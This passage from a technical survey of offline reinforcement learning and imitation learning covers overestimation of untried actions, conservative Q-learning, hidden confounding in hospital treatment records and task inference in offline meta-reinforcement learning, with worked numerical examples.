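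*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes getting that spread by adding random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, which avoids having to question the expert repeatedly. An engineer can do this with a robot arm, but a hospital can't randomly vary its patients' doses, and the method can't be applied to records that already exist.

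Gahlawat and colleagues point out that outside disturbances and an inaccurate model of the machine can push even a perfectly cloned policy into unfamiliar states. They therefore combine a training method that limits the effect of copying errors with a separate controller that counteracts disturbances. In a changed task, a new floor or a heavier load can act on a robot like a constant disturbance.

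### How untried actions come to look best

Offline reinforcement learning can in principle learn to recover from mistakes by stitching records together. Let Q(s, a) be its estimate of the value of action a in state s. Q-learning, on which many offline methods build, goes through the records and moves each estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state, and γ is the discount factor. The maximum covers every action a′ available in the next state, whether or not anyone ever took it there. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, a study of chemical process control, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) trace the overestimation to this term, because it uses estimates for state-action pairs that are missing from the data.

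Suppose all 25 possible doses would give patients in some state the same 80% chance of survival. Clinicians often used five of these doses, and the estimates for those are exactly right. They never tried the other 20, and the estimates for those are right on average, but each is off by a random amount, typically about five percentage points. The highest of these 20 estimates will be about 89% on average. At least one will almost certainly be above 80%, since the chance that all 20 errors are downward is about one in a million. The policy picks the dose with the highest estimate, so it will almost certainly pick the untried dose whose survival rate is most overestimated.

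The error then spreads backwards through the records. The inflated 89 becomes the target for the dose that led to this state. If the estimates for untried doses at that earlier step scatter around 89 in the same way, their maximum averages about 98. One step further back it is about 108, an impossible survival rate of 108%. In a task without a fixed end, an upward error of b points per step can add up to b / (1 − γ), or 100 times b when γ is 0.99.

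A learner that can run trials soon corrects such errors, because it takes the overvalued action, gets a poor result and lowers the estimate. An offline learner never gets that result. More records of the same kind may not help, since they would lack the same actions. Durkin and colleagues note that the usual remedies in reinforcement learning, such as checking against a second set of estimates, reduce the overestimation only slightly. Overestimation probably also explains why the offline version of soft actor-critic scored −2.4 on HalfCheetah. The algorithm computes its target from actions chosen by its own policy instead of taking a maximum, but the policy is trained to choose actions with high estimates.

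### Why more data can make estimates worse

Errors can grow even if the target contains no maximum. In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) showed this for the simpler problem of estimating the value of a fixed policy, where the target uses the action that the policy would take in the next state.

A small example shows how the errors grow. State A leads to state B, and B leads to the end. There are no rewards, so both states have a value of zero. The program represents A by the number 1 and B by the number 2, and estimates each state's value as θ times its number. The correct θ is therefore 0. Suppose θ starts slightly too high, and the program repeatedly refits it by least squares, with γ = 0.99.

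With one record of each step, every round multiplies θ by 1.98 / 5, or about 0.4, and the error soon disappears. With five records of the step from A to B for each record of the step from B to the end, the factor becomes 9.9 / 9, or 1.1, and after 100 rounds the initial error has grown almost 14,000-fold. The extra records are all accurate, but they give more weight to a step whose target depends on the estimate for B and relatively less to the records that show B's true value.

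Wang and colleagues derived the general form of this factor and then looked for the effect in six standard simulated control tasks. They made the conditions favourable by describing states with features from a neural network already trained on the same task, and by always including many runs of the policy under evaluation in the data. In Walker2d, a task with a simulated two-legged robot, they started with a million samples from that policy. Adding samples from random behaviour made the estimates less accurate. Adding data from weaker policies instead had similar results, and careful tuning did not solve the problem. They concluded that the methods were stable "only under extremely mild distribution shift".

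These experiments are now five years old and tested simple methods of estimating values, not the most capable ways of learning a policy. Wang and colleagues did not conclude that offline reinforcement learning is impossible. They did criticise the common practice, in the successes reported by then, of tuning methods by running the resulting policies in the simulator, which a hospital that has only its records can't do.

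Later work avoids the instability more than it removes it, mostly by keeping the calculation close to the recorded actions. Implicit Q-learning, for example, never evaluates an untried action. It replaces the maximum in the target with an estimate of what the better recorded actions achieve in the next state. It learns this estimate by penalising errors unevenly. When its setting τ is 0.9, an estimate that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is too high, which pushes the estimate towards the value of the best recorded actions. At 0.5, it would learn the average value of the recorded actions.

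Durkin and colleagues tried this method and behaviour cloning on a simulated reactor that makes plastics, using data from ordinary controllers with varied settings. Both methods had trouble holding the reactor exactly at its target. The researchers then added a step that corrects each action using a learned cost model. With this step, the learned policies could do better than traditional controllers and remained stable in all three scenarios, a start-up and two changes of product. The result is encouraging, but the researchers tested the policies on the same simulated reactor that had produced the data.

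### Conservative training

Another approach is to keep the estimates for all actions but lower those that the records don't support. Conservative Q-learning, a popular method that dates from 2020, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = average of (target − Q(s, a))² + α × average of [log Σ over b of exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

Both averages run over the recorded states s and actions a, while b runs over all the actions available in state s. The first term in the square brackets is close to the highest estimate in that state, so the penalty is large when some other action has a much higher estimate than the recorded one. In the dosing example, an estimate of 80 for the recorded dose and 89 for an untried one gives a penalty of about 9. If training lowers the estimate for the untried dose to 75, the penalty falls almost to zero.

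The expression in square brackets is also the log loss from behaviour cloning, for a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q. Conservative Q-learning is therefore a mixture of Q-learning and cloning, and α sets the proportions. When α is zero, it is ordinary Q-learning and can favour actions whose values it overestimates. As α grows, the policy becomes more like a clone and has less chance of improving on the people who made the records.

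Conservatism is most justified when the task stays the same and errors do serious harm. If no clinician ever gave a certain dose to patients in a certain state, there may have been a good reason, and a high estimate of its value is probably a mistake. A conservative policy is less likely to choose a dangerous untried treatment, though it may also miss a better one.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

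Conservatism can also help a policy do well when it is trained on the wrong rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 policies in total, using five offline algorithms. One task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot should move forward as fast as it can without falling. Policies trained on wrong rewards often did much better there than a clone, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards.

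The explanation is in how the data were collected. A recording of Hopper stops when the robot falls, so the longest recordings show the best behaviour. A pessimistic method gives a low value to anything that leads outside the data, so it favours behaviour that the recordings cover for a long time, which in Hopper means staying upright. Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct".

A clone doesn't have this advantage, because it also copies the early steps of recordings that ended badly. In a small grid world where the agent had to reach a key and avoid lava, a clone failed, but a pessimistic method succeeded with all three kinds of wrong reward. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method finds a nearly optimal policy if either the rewards are right or the data are biased in this helpful way.

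The bias is not always there. In HalfCheetah, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so length is unrelated to quality, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than a clone. Correct rewards also mattered more when the data came from many different policies, because a policy could then stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor. Conservative Q-learning was among the less robust algorithms, and with wrong rewards it mostly failed on Walker2d.

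These findings affect how much we can conclude from benchmark scores. An offline method may score well because of how the data was collected rather than because it optimized the reward. Li and colleagues suggest also training each method on wrong rewards to see how much of its score remains.

They also warn that the bias can work against the user, in which case even the right reward won't produce the right behaviour. This might happen in intensive care, where patients who recover quickly leave early, so a long record may be a sign of a slow recovery. A method that favoured long records would then prefer the wrong treatments, unless its designers made it treat discharge as a success.

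A policy that behaves much the same whatever its rewards can be protected against a badly written reward, but it may also fail to respond when somebody changes the rewards on purpose for a new task. Suppose an engineer wants Hopper to move backwards and relabels the old recordings with rewards for doing so. Since the recordings show a robot moving forwards, a very pessimistic method may well produce a policy that still moves forwards.

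### When the recorded actions are the wrong ones

A conservative method gives untried actions a low value because it lacks evidence about them, not because they are known to be bad. Suppose clinicians always gave dose A, which saves 80% of patients, and never dose B, which would save 70%. The low estimate for B then leads to the right choice. On a new ward with different patients, A might save 50% and B 85%. The policy would still give A because its estimates come from the old ward, and more records from the old ward would only strengthen that preference.

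Conservative Q-learning also applies its penalty only in recorded states. In a state that never occurs in the data, nothing directly keeps the estimated value of a harmful action low. The penalty's effect may carry over from similar states, but this is less reliable the less the new state resembles them. Ni and colleagues similarly suggest that conservative policies may be brittle in unfamiliar states because training rarely covers those states explicitly. They still regard small errors that compound as a practical problem for offline reinforcement learning in 2026.

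The policy may also have difficulty adapting if it keeps learning in the new task, because an action that training has made extremely unlikely is hard to rediscover. If the policy picks dose B once in a million steps, it will take a million steps on average to try it. Further reinforcement learning may not help much, because it often strengthens actions that are already likely, which can narrow the range of actions further.

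Ni and colleagues therefore propose that offline training keep uncertain but promising actions available, so that the policy can try them and correct itself. This would suit a warehouse robot that can drop a few parcels while it learns. Ni and colleagues argue that such a policy can still avoid serious risks, but on a hospital ward every trial of an unproven dose could harm a patient.

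## False causes learned from the records

The errors described so far come from gaps in the records, such as rare states and untried actions. A policy can also misjudge an action that appears thousands of times in the records, if people chose that action for reasons that also affected the outcome. More records of the same kind make the estimate more precise but don't remove this error.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

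Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with a severe form of a disease and 1,000 with a mild form. A drug cuts deaths from 50% to 40% among severe patients and from 10% to 5% among mild ones. Doctors gave it to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| Severe, untreated | 200 | 100 | 50% |
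| Mild, treated | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| All treated | 1,000 | 330 | 33% |
| All untreated | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |

The drug helps both groups, but treated patients died more often because most of them were already severely ill. If the chart doesn't show severity, a policy that learns from outcomes will withhold the drug from everyone, and 30% of patients will die. If a coin toss decided who got the drug, 26.25% would die, and if everyone got it, 22.5% would. The learned policy therefore does worse than random choice, even though the patients, the drug and the goal are the same as in the records.

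With two million patients instead of 2,000, the death rates would still be 33% and 18%. Conservative training doesn't help either, because both actions are common in the data.

A clone does less damage here. Without severity as an input, it learns only that doctors treat half of all patients, so it treats half of them at random. Its death rate is therefore the same as the coin toss's, slightly higher than the 25.5% under the doctors. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example from driving, in which a person brakes when they see the tail light of the car in front. Without the tail light as an input, a clone may brake as often as the person did, but not at the right moments.

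Hidden confounding can also make a harmful treatment look good. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) give the example of hormone replacement therapy, which an observational study suggested cut coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In a parallel randomised trial, however, researchers had to stop the hormone treatment early because it dangerously increased heart disease. One proposed explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well, which the data did not capture.

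### Evidence from hospital records

A confounder can be recorded in the chart and still be missing from the policy's inputs. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy learned from 21,189 intensive-care stays. The program sorted each four-hour period into one of 200 states by patient similarity. If a state contains both healthier patients and patients in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, the policy has to treat them alike. The healthier patients received less treatment and survived more often, so less treatment looks better for everyone in that state. Liu and colleagues found that this biases learned policies against large fluid volumes and high vasopressor doses.

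To reduce the mixing, the researchers gave more weight to measurements that correlated with treatment, clinical condition and survival before sorting patients into states. With the new grouping, patients with and without shock who shared a state had received more similar vasopressor doses, which suggests that the states captured more of what the doctors had acted on. But some bias probably remained. The study estimated that a policy of no vasopressors and minimal fluid would do about as well as the clinicians, which is hard to believe because patients in septic shock need drugs to keep up their blood pressure.

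In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) looked for confounding in a registry of 129,033 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis used the 44,894 patients admitted after a 2018 guideline change. Each policy chose among six drug strategies for preventing further clots, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, scored from 0 to 6. Rhee tried five families of offline algorithms and 14 versions of the reward, and used an off-policy estimator to compare the learned policies with the doctors' decisions.

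With a standard reward, conservative Q-learning seemed to do slightly better than the doctors. The gain was larger when the reward also penalized the policy when patients got worse in the first 72 hours. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from their condition before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. Rhee adjusted the penalty in the same way.

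| Reward based on | Apparent gain | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | 0.0069 | 0.0033 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | 0.0101 | 0.0025 |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | 0.0133 | −0.0004 |

The adjustment removed about half of the apparent gain in the first row, three-quarters in the second and all of it in the third. None of the adjusted gains differs significantly from zero. Even before adjustment, the gains were tiny compared with 0.167, the value of one point on the disability scale.

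Rhee also reports that confounding in the disability score accounts for 218.6% of a change in the results. Adjusting only the disability score lowered the estimate by 0.0167, from 0.0101 to about −0.0065. Adjusting the penalty as well raised it to 0.0025, for a net drop of 0.0076. The 218.6% is the first drop as a percentage of the net drop, but it is easy to misread as a share of the gain.

A standard check, the E-value, did not detect this. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was about 18, which looks reassuring, but the check does not cover differences in prognosis that are already part of the reward.

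The drop is harder to interpret as evidence about the drugs. Subtracting a prediction based on a patient's condition before treatment shifts the true value of every policy by the same amount, so the gain would not have changed with a perfect estimator. The drop therefore suggests that the original estimates partly reflected how ill the patients were, but it doesn't prove that better drug choices would make no difference. Rhee describes the adjustment as a stress test, not a measure of treatment benefit, and estimates that it could hide up to 27% of a real effect. The doctors also followed the guidelines closely, which may have left little to improve.

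### When more information makes a copy worse

A clone can also fail because it has too many inputs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the records, the light is on in nearly every image where the driver is braking, so a clone can fit the data well by braking only when the light is on. On the road it may never start to brake, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. A clone that can't see the dashboard has to learn when to brake from other cues, such as a pedestrian in front of the car.

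To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained two sets of clones on the same demonstrations in five simulated tasks, including the one-legged Hopper robot and the video game Pong. One set received the expert's previous action as an extra input. Both sets predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. When the clones performed the tasks themselves, those without the extra input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

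The paper also cites another group's driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone that received the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average). The number of collisions varied widely, however.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attribute this problem to compounding mistakes of the kind that Ross and Bagnell analysed, rather than to false causes. If a clone relies on its previous action and brakes once by mistake, it will keep braking, which leads to states that are rare in the records. Unlike severity in the drug example, the previous action is not a hidden confounder, because it is among the clone's inputs. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a model flexible enough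 to represent the expert's rule, cloning would learn the right rule.

This disagreement affects the choice of remedy. More varied demonstrations, such as many in which a driver starts or stops braking, can teach a clone to ignore the brake light, but more patient charts would not correct the drug policy if they still omitted severity.

Most later work addresses particular versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with cloned policies that repeat their previous action, which can keep a cloned driver stopped. Because the researchers knew in advance which information was misleading, their method could work from fixed records alone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In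 the demonstrations, each movement usually occurred with a particular background colour. The researchers identified the demonstrations that caused failures and rebalanced the data, after which the robot succeeded 84% of the time.

Teaching a policy the right concept does not always help. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit code, which required keeping track of how many buttons it had pressed. They then trained its network to report this number as well. The reports became more accurate on new expert demonstrations, but in the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The researchers conclude that the demonstrations cover too few of the possible histories. They instead give the policy only a few key past images, such as those of button presses.

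In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) say nobody has shown that a fix for one form of causal confusion works for another. They found a new form in a small network that learns from human takeovers how to correct a large robot model. They prove that if this network receives the large model's proposed action as an input, training it is equivalent to cloning the human from scratch, however much data there is. They therefore left that input out. Their system raised the success rate on a real task, inserting a plug into a socket, from 10% to 53.3% with two hours of human data.

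### When the hidden factor changes

A hidden confounder can do even more harm if its distribution differs between the records and deployment. In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study experts who acted on a factor that is missing from the records but that the policy can observe when deployed.

Suppose there are two types of patient, A and B, and two doses, each right for one type. The records show that an expert gave the low dose to 70% of patients and the high dose to 30%, but they don't include the patients' types. The low dose could be right for type A, if 70% of the patients were type A, or for type B, if only 30% were type A, and the records fit both explanations equally well.

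On a new ward, the chart includes each patient's type, and 70% of patients are type B. A learner that assumes the old ward had the same mix will infer that the low dose is for type B. If 70% of the old ward's patients were type A, the learner will give every patient on the new ward the wrong dose, whereas choosing at random would give the right dose half the time.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such failures are possible whenever the hidden factor doesn't affect how states change and has at least as many possible values as there are actions. There are then always two expert policies that fit the records equally well, and each could be the best policy or the worst, depending on the unknown reward. In a simulated recommender system, an imitator trained on 100 expert records was optimal when the users had the same distribution as in the records. Its score fell as the distribution shifted,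 and when the researchers fully mirrored the distribution, it learned a disastrous policy while still appearing to imitate the expert well.

The records are still useful under certain conditions, as long as they include every type that occurs in use. One such condition is that the hidden factor affects how states change but not the reward. For instance, two types of patient might respond differently to a dose, while the goal for both is recovery. In this case, any policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies of states and actions is optimal, but the learner has to run policies in the new setting to find one.

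The records can also help if the learner can run trials and observe the rewards. Tennenholtz and colleagues give extra weight to the recorded runs that best match the states and actions of the current policy, and they prove that their algorithm reaches an optimal policy whatever the shift. In simulations of a robot that feeds, dresses, bathes or gives drinks to disabled people, learning worked better with expert records than without them, and correcting for the shift could improve the results further.

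### Recording the factor, or limiting its influence

The most direct remedy is to record the confounder and include it in the policy's inputs. In the drug example, comparing patients of equal severity reveals the drug's benefit. This works only if someone knows which factor is missing and if, at every level of severity, some patients got the drug and others didn't. Kallus and Zhou point out that no dataset can prove that nothing else is missing. Recording everything can also introduce false causes, as the brake light shows, but designers can leave out inputs they know are effects of the action.

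If the factor remains hidden, it may still be possible to limit how much it could matter. Kallus and Zhou use a number Γ (gamma), which is at least 1, and assume that

1/Γ ≤ (odds of treatment given the chart and the hidden factor) / (odds of treatment given the chart alone) ≤ Γ

When Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the drug example, half of all patients got the drug, so the odds of getting it, based on the chart alone, were even. The odds were 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so Γ has to be at least 4.

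The method then considers every way Γ allows the patients to be reweighted, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result relative to a baseline policy. Suppose the baseline is to treat everyone. Without reweighting, withholding the drug appears to reduce the death rate by 15 percentage points. But if Γ is 4, a patient who died may count up to four times as much as a survivor, or only a quarter as much. The death rate could then be anywhere from 11% to 66% if everyone gets the drug, and from 5% to 47% if nobody does. Because withholding the drug might be much worse, the method keeps the baseline, as it would here for any Γ above about 1.5.

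Kallus and Zhou prove that their policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. The guarantee holds if Γ is large enough and every patient had some chance of each treatment. But the guarantee is only as good as the baseline. If the baseline treated nobody, the method would keep that policy, and 30% of patients would die.

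Analysts can't determine the right value of Γ from the data alone, though too small a value removes the protection and too large a value prevents useful changes. Kallus and Zhou suggest measuring how much the odds of treatment change when a recorded factor such as age is left out, then asking whether an unrecorded factor could plausibly matter as much.

They tested the method on the hormone therapy data, training policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluating them on 13,594 from the randomised trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial bonus for treatment, and they varied the size of the bonus. With a moderate bonus, policies that ignored hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policy did better for some values of Γ. With a large bonus, the robust policy was too cautious and did worse than an ordinary one.

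*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search over weights, which can be unstable, with a formula for the tightest possible bounds. This can avoid some unnecessary caution, but somebody still has to choose Γ. Both methods deal only with how doctors chose treatments in the past, so neither protects patients if the drug works differently on a new ward.

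### Relations that stay the same

Another approach, invariant learning, uses only relations that hold in every setting. De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy is most robust if it relies only on the true causes of the expert's actions, because a change of setting can alter how a brake light relates to braking but not why the expert brakes for a pedestrian. *Invariant Risk Minimization* tests a similar idea on coloured digits.

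Suppose doctors at another hospital gave the drug to half of the severe patients and half of the mild ones. There, 22.5% of treated patients and 30% of untreated ones would die, so the drug would look helpful. The conflict with the original hospital's figures is a warning that the overall death rates are unreliable, even if neither hospital recorded severity. If both had recorded it, the learner would find the same effect of the drug at each level of severity in both places, and could rely on that effect.

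This works only if the settings differ in what produces the false relation. If doctors at both hospitals treated 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, the drug would look equally harmful in both places, and the false relation would pass the test. Learning the true causes of an expert's decisions is also not enough if a change in the task, such as a new drug formulation, makes those decisions wrong.

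### Finding the cause by experiment

A learner that can run trials can test which inputs matter. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network with random inputs hidden so that it could act as a different policy for each subset of inputs. They then ran some of these policies and used the total rewards to choose which inputs to keep. This method identified the true causes after tens of runs in Hopper and another simple control task. They also asked the expert what to do in states where the policies' actions differed most. This second method needed far fewer questions than DAgger in the two control tasks, but it failed in the Atari games.

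The method requires inputs that correspond to separate factors, so the researchers had to train another network to extract them from images. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids both rewards and questions to the expert by controlling the state in which a system starts. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, its method never removes an input that the expert used, and demonstrates the method on two simple simulated systems.

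The medical equivalent is a randomised trial. If chance decides who gets the drug, severely and mildly ill patients are equally likely to receive it, and severity no longer distorts the comparison, even if nobody records it. A trial with about 540 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the drug's benefit at the usual 5% significance threshold.

A trial is justified only if doctors don't already know which treatment is better, and its result may not apply to people unlike those who took part. The hormone trial, for example, included few younger women, although Kallus and Zhou note that the therapy could benefit them. A policy for younger women would therefore still depend partly on observational data.

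## Policies that must infer which task they face

Records often come from many related tasks, and a policy can learn from the differences between them. Suppose a dataset covers many hospitals, and some chart norepinephrine doses as the salt and others as the base, without recording which. A single dosing rule learned from all of them would give too little at one kind of hospital and too much at the other. A more flexible policy could start cautiously at a new hospital, infer the convention from how blood pressure responds, and adjust its doses. Researchers call this offline meta-reinforcement learning when the policy is trained only on fixed records from earlier tasks.

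### Estimating the task from recent experience

In most such systems, an encoder, usually a neural network, turns recent states, actions and rewards (the context) into a short list of numbers, z, which serves as the task estimate. The policy uses z and the current state to pick an action. The system then adds the result to the context and repeats the process.

z = q(context), action = π(state, z)

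The weights of both networks stay fixed during this loop and only z changes, so adaptation can be quick. In most of the simulated tests in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision* (Pong, Nair and colleagues, 2022), a policy had three runs of 200 steps to adapt to a new task.

During training, the encoder learns to give similar estimates for records from the same task and different estimates for records from different tasks. It can do this in two ways. It can tell hospitals apart by how patients respond to a dose, or by the habits of the doctors, such as a preference for giving fluids early. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning*, write this as

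I(z; context) = I(z; outcomes | states, actions) + I(z; states, actions)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. What z reveals about outcomes, given the states and actions, reflects the task. What it reveals about the states and actions themselves largely reflects who was acting. Doctors' habits are a marker, like the coloured stickers on the parcels, and they vanish from the context as soon as the learned policy takes over from the doctors.

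### When the policy gathers its own evidence

Pong and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", that could infer only from rewards which direction to walk. When they gave the trained policy context from the records, the ant walked in many different directions, as the tasks required. With context from its own exploration, it went only up and to the left, and its score dropped. The policy's weights were identical in both cases, so the task estimate must have caused the difference. A real robot might have the same trouble if people steered it smoothly in the records but it moved jerkily on its own.

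Qian and colleagues measured this gap for four earlier methods and their own, MetaSTAR. The table shows average returns on new tasks. In the second task, a point-like robot has to find a hidden target and gets a reward only when it is close to the target.

| Method | Ant direction, recorded context | Ant direction, own context | Hidden target, recorded context | Hidden target, own context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
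| FOCAL | 194 | 115 | 28 | 5 |
| CSRO | 141 | 109 | 13 | 4 |
| CORRO | 183 | 149 | 38 | 10 |
| UNICORN | 210 | 140 | 40 | 6 |
| MetaSTAR | 236 | 230 | 42 | 21 |

MetaSTAR derives z from a network that is also trained to predict what happens next, which favours information about the task over habits. This nearly closed the gap for the ant but only narrowed it for the hidden target. When a simulated cheetah had to run at a given speed, MetaSTAR's return fell from −33 to −60, about as much as the other methods' returns did. The gap was small for a hopping robot whose mass and friction varied, perhaps because almost any hop gives some information about the robot's mass, whereas missing the target gives little information.

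Qian and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that if a measure of prediction mismatch is at most ε, changing the behaviour policy shifts the distribution of z by at most √(2ε) in total variation distance. That distance can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.5. Their training stops reducing the mismatch once it reaches 1, so the measured scores are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

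Pong and colleagues instead let the policy explore after offline training. It receives no true rewards during this stage, but a model learned from the offline data supplies artificial ones. The encoder stays unchanged while the policy learns to act on the estimates the encoder produces from the policy's own experience. Afterwards, the ant walked in many directions with either kind of context. In all six test environments, the method performed nearly as well as one that used true rewards during this stage, though it still requires an environment where the policy can explore safely.

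### Why scores from records can be too high

*Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the mismatch can also make a policy look far better than it is. The proof uses a case that can be pictured as ten doors and ten tasks, with a prize behind a different door in each task. A policy gets ten tries and earns one point each time it opens the right door.

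The records come from experts who knew their task and went straight to the right door, so every door appears in the data and every recorded opening earned a point. An evaluation based on these records predicts ten points for any policy that opens doors.

In use, the policy doesn't know which door is right. The best it can do is try the doors in turn and stay with the right one once it finds it. If it succeeds on try k, it earns 11 − k points. Each k from 1 to 10 is equally likely, so the average is 5.5, and the records overstate the result by at least 4.5. With H tries and H doors, for any H of at least three, the gap is at least

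H − (H + 1)/2 = (H − 1)/2

H counts all the steps available for adaptation, not just those in one run. The result shows that an offline score can be wrong by this much, not that every offline score is. But a real policy could easily do worse than 5.5, because the records contain no empty doors and so don't show what to do after finding one. A policy that kept opening the first door it chose would average one point, the same as choosing at random.

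Neither more records of the same kind nor conservative training would help, because the records already cover every door well. Until the policy has identified its task, the task acts as a hidden confounder, because it determined both the expert's choice and the reward. Comparing several learned models wouldn't reveal the error either, because all of them would predict a prize behind every door and be wrong nine times out of ten.

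As a remedy, Wang and colleagues have the policy guess a task, act on that guess for a whole run, and update its estimate of the task only from runs that resemble the records. In the doors example, the policy ignores empty doors and keeps guessing until it finds one with a reward. They found that the most effective way to identify runs that resemble the records was to keep those with the highest returns.

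In tests on 50 sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, with an expert's return scaled to 1, the method scored 0.73, compared with 0.53 for FOCAL, which used all of its own runs as context. MACAW, which adapts by updating its weights, scored 0.68 when it received expert demonstrations of the new task but only 0.18 when it had to rely on its own experience. The method assumes that the records show reasonably good behaviour, so that a high return is a sign of familiarity. It also has to make wrong guesses before it finds a right one.

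### Tasks outside the training range

A policy can fail even with an accurate task estimate if the new task lies outside the range it trained on, because it has never received such a value of z. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called PLATO. It takes the estimates for the training tasks and pushes them outwards, away from their average, to create imaginary tasks just beyond the training range. Estimates near the edge move furthest. Ten learned models then predict two to five steps of each imaginary task, and the policy trains on these steps with the weight

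w = 1 / (1 + λu)

where u is the models' disagreement and λ sets the degree of caution. The value estimates still come only from real records.

Jeong and colleagues compared PLATO with five earlier methods on eight families of simulated tasks. In the table, mass and friction are multiples of their normal values, and higher returns are better.

| Task family | Training range | Test range | Best earlier method | PLATO |
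|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, direction | Rear half-circle | 45° either side of straight ahead | 68 | 139 |
| Ant, goal | 0.8 or 1.2 away, right half | 1.6 away, left half | −480 | −472 |
| Cheetah, speed | 1.1–3.0 | 0.1–0.5 and 3.6–4.0 | −188 | −179 |
| Humanoid, direction | Rear half-circle | 45° either side of straight ahead | 687 | 806 |
| Hopper, mass | 0.66–1.52 | 0.44–0.53 and 1.95–2.25 | 494 | 508 |
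| Hopper, friction | 0.66–1.52 | 0.44–0.53 and 1.95–2.25 | 366 | 369 |
| Walker, mass | 0.66–1.52 | 0.44–0.53 and 1.95–2.25 | 366 | 401 |
| Walker, friction | 0.66–1.52 | 0.44–0.53 and 1.95–2.25 | 454 | 649 |

PLATO had the highest average every time, though for both hopper families, the ant's goals and the cheetah, its lead was smaller than the variation between training runs. Scores also dropped sharply outside the range. Within it, PLATO scored 617 on the ant's directions and −61 on the cheetah's speeds. For each unseen task, the encoder received records from an agent trained on that task. The results therefore do not reflect the gap that Pong and colleagues found, which a deployed policy would also face.

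Jeong and colleagues don't report a random policy's score, but their reward formulas allow a rough estimate if the returns are plain sums over 200 steps. In the goal task, an ant that stood still would lose about two points per step for its distance from the goal and score about −405, which is better than all six methods. An ant that moved at random near its starting point would lose about 50 more points for effort and score about −460, still slightly better than PLATO.

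In the direction task, the ant gets one point per step for staying upright, so standing still would earn about 200, again more than any of the methods. Moving randomly would earn roughly −70, because the penalties would exceed that bonus. The earlier methods scored between −49 and 68, so the weakest did little better than random movements. The humanoid gets five points per step for staying upright, up to 1,000 in total, so its score of 806 is little evidence that it walked the right way. The gain on the walker's friction task is more convincing, because standing still there would earn only about 200.

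Qian and colleagues also tested MetaSTAR outside its training range with context from its own experience, which combined the two problems. The ant had trained on three-quarters of all directions, and the test used the remaining quarter. MetaSTAR's return fell from 269 to 59. The four earlier methods, which had scored between 75 and 200 within the range, scored about zero or below, with CORRO lowest at −40. Since the reward measures speed in the required direction, these ants made almost no progress. With the hidden target, MetaSTAR's return fell from 36 to 7, slightly below CORRO's 10.

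### Where PLATO's guarantee ends

Jeong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a policy's return can change between a training task and a new one:

difference in return ≤ L × reach

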